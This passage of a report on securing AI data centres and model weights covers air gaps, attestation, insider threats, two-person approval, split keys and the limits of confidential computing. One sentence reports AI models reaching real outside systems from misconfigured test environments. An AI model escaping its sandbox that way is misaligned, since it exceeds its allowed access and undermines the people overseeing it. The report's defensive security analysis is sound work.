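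Repairs are slow too. Suppose a facility has 1,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, 5% of the GPUs fail each year, and technicians may enter once a quarter. About 12 GPUs fail between visits. If each failure stops a whole server, nearly a tenth of the capacity is idle by the next visit. The operator can buy spare servers to cover the loss, but they are expensive. The operator also can't simply return a failed drive or GPU to the manufacturer under warranty if it has processed secrets.

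An intermittent service is a slightly odd fit for emergency response unless it is used to plan in advance. National security work suits it better because its users already accept slow procedures and closed rooms.

Training would be harder to fit inside such limits. Thiergart and colleagues keep systems with direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves", each in one building, with a limit on outgoing bandwidth. Anything too large to send within that limit has to travel between buildings on encrypted storage devices. They concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

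### What a boundary proves about a machine

Physical and administrative boundaries surround the machines, so in attestation terms they support the claim about location and custody but give only indirect evidence about a machine's identity, integrity or present state.

| Boundary | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and guards | Strangers probably haven't touched the machine since it arrived | What arrived, and what authorised people did to it |
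| Locked cage | Other customers in the building can't easily reach it | Who else has a key |
| Air gap (no link to outside networks) | Nobody outside can send it commands directly | What it runs, and what comes in on storage devices |
| Private network | An outsider first needs an admitted machine or a credential | Whether an admitted machine is already compromised |

A claim of an air gap should also specify which network the gap surrounds. The network that Thiergart and colleagues call air-gapped has no connection to outside networks, but it may span several cities, so cables carrying encrypted traffic still leave the building. The draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on each link between sites, and it lists as an open question whether even that is enough against a state.

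The draft requires attestation even behind an air gap. Accelerators in a weight enclave must authenticate one another with keys held in hardware and must be able to prove their configuration to a remote party, without relying on the host. The air gap makes this harder to run because NVIDIA's remote verifier is out of reach. The verifier has to be local, and somebody has to bring in new reference values and revocation lists. An incoming diode suits that task because the verifier only needs to receive data. If the deliveries stop, the verifier either rejects healthy machines when its data expire or keeps accepting revoked ones.

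### Four ways through a sound wall

A server may arrive with an implant already in its firmware, and fences and guards won't keep that out. Isolation still helps, because the implant can't easily receive commands or send out data. But it could corrupt results without any outside connection, or transmit by radio or through the power line. Thiergart and colleagues require shielding and power conditioning against such signals, and counterfeit detection, inspection and testing of components before use. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy research group IAPS, recommends that the Commerce Department map where data-centre components come from and discourage buying them from China. A map of suppliers helps a buyer decide which parts to inspect first, but it doesn't show whether a particular part is sound.

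Authorised insiders can cross the boundary without having to defeat it. The SL5 draft allows only staff in its highest vetting tier to enter the protected area unescorted, and at least two must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's technician, needs a continuous escort, and the operator logs what they do. An escort may not understand what the technician is typing, so escorting works best against someone who wants to attach a device or carry off a drive. The draft also relies on vetting, but leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help.

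The operator must also open the boundary regularly for maintenance and updates. A technician's laptop, a replacement network card and a drive holding a software release all cross the air gap, and each can carry code. At SL5, RAND would keep outside devices off the isolated network even when staff need one to debug a serious production fault. The SL5 draft requires all code for a weight enclave to pass testing and be signed before it enters, and prohibits interactive programming inside. Data can also be dangerous, since a training file or a prompt can contain an attack on the model. The draft requires outside data to stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening, but states that no known screening is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

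When a technician replaces a failed management controller, the new one may have older firmware, and its port may take an address from the general office network. The server can still restart with matching host measurements and resume its job. Both mistakes could last for years unless the repair procedure requires the server to go through admission again, as a new server would.

The last of the four problems in that example, a connection that staff believe is absent, is probably the hardest to notice because nothing stops working. The cause might be a shared management port, a wireless chip in cooling equipment or a firewall rule that somebody added temporarily. Disclosures in July 2026 showed that AI models had reached real outside systems from misconfigured test environments.

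A network diagram records only the intended design. To test the network itself, staff can place a sender inside and a receiver outside and try every route they can think of, including management ports and wireless. RAND's 2024 list for SL4 includes similar tests, with automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. Failed attempts are good evidence about the routes tried but not about routes nobody thought of, so physical sweeps for unknown devices are still necessary. A data diode makes inspection easier, because an inspector can look at one fibre and confirm that it has no return transmitter.

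### Who controls the machines

Credentials and contracts define an administrative boundary, which rarely matches the physical boundary. Two servers in separate locked rooms are within the same administrative boundary if a single account can reconfigure both. RAND's partitions would lose much of their value if the same password opened all of them.

In a colocation site, the landlord controls the doors to a building where tenants run their own machines. Apple, for example, depends on its colocation operators for guards and access lists. A tenant's lock keeps out its neighbours, but the landlord may hold a spare key for fires and leaks. Conversely, a contractor may administer the machines from another country through a remote-support account, without ever entering the building or appearing in the guards' visitor log.

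NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) examines threats and security gaps in AI data centres. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, the draft treats security as a responsibility shared among operators, tenants and model owners, with most of the emphasis on operators. Shared responsibility works only if the contract specifies who does what. Otherwise, the operator and the tenant may each assume that the other checks the management controllers, leaving them unchecked.

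Shared credentials also make logs less useful as evidence. If six technicians use one administrator account, the log shows that the account changed the firmware at 2 a.m. but not who did it. When one of the six leaves, someone has to change the password on every system that uses it. Separate accounts cost much less than the other measures in this section.

Attestation is weakened most when one team controls both the machines and the reference values, because a member of that team can install altered firmware and then approve its hash. Separation of duties means splitting a task so that no one person or team can complete it. The platform team could install firmware but not edit the list of approved hashes. A second team would calculate each new hash, and a third person would approve the change.

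Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single action. Its benefit depends on how many people are eligible to approve, which a simple calculation can show if we assume that each employee independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt.

| Rule | Chance that corrupt staff can approve an action |
|---|---|
| Any one of 20 people | 18% |
| Any two of 20 people | 1.7% |
| One from each of two teams of 10 | 0.9% |
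| Any two of 5 people | 0.1% |

Cutting the group from 20 to 5 helps more than drawing the approvers from separate teams. In 2024, some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The calculation supports the first group, but it optimistically assumes that approvers fail independently. A foreign intelligence service that recruits one employee may use that person to find the second, and one corrupt employee is enough if the other approver is tired and clicks "accept" without reading.

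The software has to enforce the rule, or a person with full administrator rights can skip it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a key. In the simplest version, one share is a random number as long as the key, and the other combines that number with the key:

`share 1 = r`

`share 2 = key XOR r`

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying it to the two shares recovers the key, but either share alone reveals nothing about it. Some machine has to combine the shares, and it briefly holds the whole key. That machine needs its own attestation, with reference values that neither shareholder can edit alone.

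An operator also needs an emergency procedure for when only one approver can be reached. Such procedures are attractive targets for attackers, so a reasonable one might let a single person shut machines down or revoke access, but never release a key or approve a new measurement.

### The hostile administrator

Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust the host's administrator. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, reaches different conclusions for different attackers, and finds that the technology isn't secure enough to protect data against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks.

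| Attacker | ANSSI's view of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same host | A useful extra layer on top of ordinary virtual machines |
| The host's administrator | The only hardware-based protection on the market, but insufficient against targeted attacks |
| Someone with physical access | Outside what the vendors claim to stop |
| The manufacturer or its suppliers | Also outside it |

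The host can also attack a confidential virtual machine without physical access. It schedules the machine and supplies its virtual devices, so it can send unexpected interrupts or malformed input that an ordinary operating system wasn't written to resist. It can also watch the timing of operations, and ANSSI notes that vendors don't regard some of these side channels as mitigated.

The first attestation report covers the memory the host loads at launch, but the host can add memory later without changing that measurement. The usual solution is a chain in which each piece of code checks the next. In October 2025 ANSSI found that no cloud offering for confidential virtual machines let a customer audit the whole chain. Providers often supplied the early firmware and the virtual TPM and didn't release the code for review. Some ran the virtual TPM outside the protected machine, next to the hypervisor.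 A customer who also stores keys in the same provider's key service has to trust that provider anyway.

ANSSI advises anyone who considers their provider hostile to choose a trusted one or use dedicated hardware in a controlled building. It still recommends switching on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, because they make many attacks harder. Attacks published since then have mostly strengthened its case. The paper's description of the cloud market is a year old and may be out of date, though ANSSI noted even then that customers could build a complete chain on their own physical servers.

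Supporters of confidential computing for weights don't necessarily see it as a replacement for physical and administrative controls. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly regarded it as the strategic next step for weight security, but said it wasn't yet ready for production. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) also advocates it for models that need SL4 or SL5, but its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, so the two sources aren't independent. RAND's list for SL4 includes confidential computing alongside increased guarding, hardware limits on output and a requirement for four independent layers, and nothing in it suggests that one could replace the others.

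Some of the confusion comes from sources that repeat vendors' claims. RAND's guide page *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a digital-asset company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". ANSSI's paper and the interposer attacks both contradict this.

Inside a guarded data centre, physical security and confidential computing complement each other fairly well. Physical security keeps people away from the memory modules, which confidential computing can't protect, while confidential computing limits what a remote administrator can read. A single insider who can both enter the room and administer the host defeats the combination, so the operator should give those two permissions to different people.

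Thiergart and colleagues describe a gap that would remain even then. On an accelerator that runs only approved operations, an attacker might still export the weights by using one operation to copy them into a buffer and another to send the buffer over the network. One proposed remedy is to bundle operations into larger units and verify that no sequence of these bundles can leak data.

Hardware that resists tampering by an attacker with physical access would reduce the dependence on guards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that leading firms expect to need between 18 months and four years to develop hardware that can resist tampering by states. If that estimate is right, RAND's claim that its data centres can be built today is true only if the walls, the procedures and the small staff make up for the lack of such hardware.

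### Attestation or outcomes

RAND defines its security levels by which attackers fail, so an operator could in principle reach one without attesting any machines. Its lists of measures are more specific, and the one for SL4 includes confidential computing, which an outsider normally confirms is on through attestation. But RAND does not present these lists as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts also disagreed more about the higher levels. At the top, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

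The SL5 Task Force's draft is firmer about accelerators because it explicitly calls for attestation. The draft is preliminary, and the group is still inviting corrections.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, state which attackers their security should stop. The code's measures for protecting unreleased weights include confidential computing on attested hardware where appropriate, but signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective.

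Older certificates are a poor guide to whether an AI cluster can safely receive weights or data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used data-centre standards weren't designed for AI training. A certificate may accurately describe locks, cameras and visitor logs but omit accelerator firmware.

The lower security levels matter more to most operators, who will never build a disconnected data centre. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for SL3 to protect against organised crime and insiders. RAND expects that an organisation could introduce them in six to twelve months.
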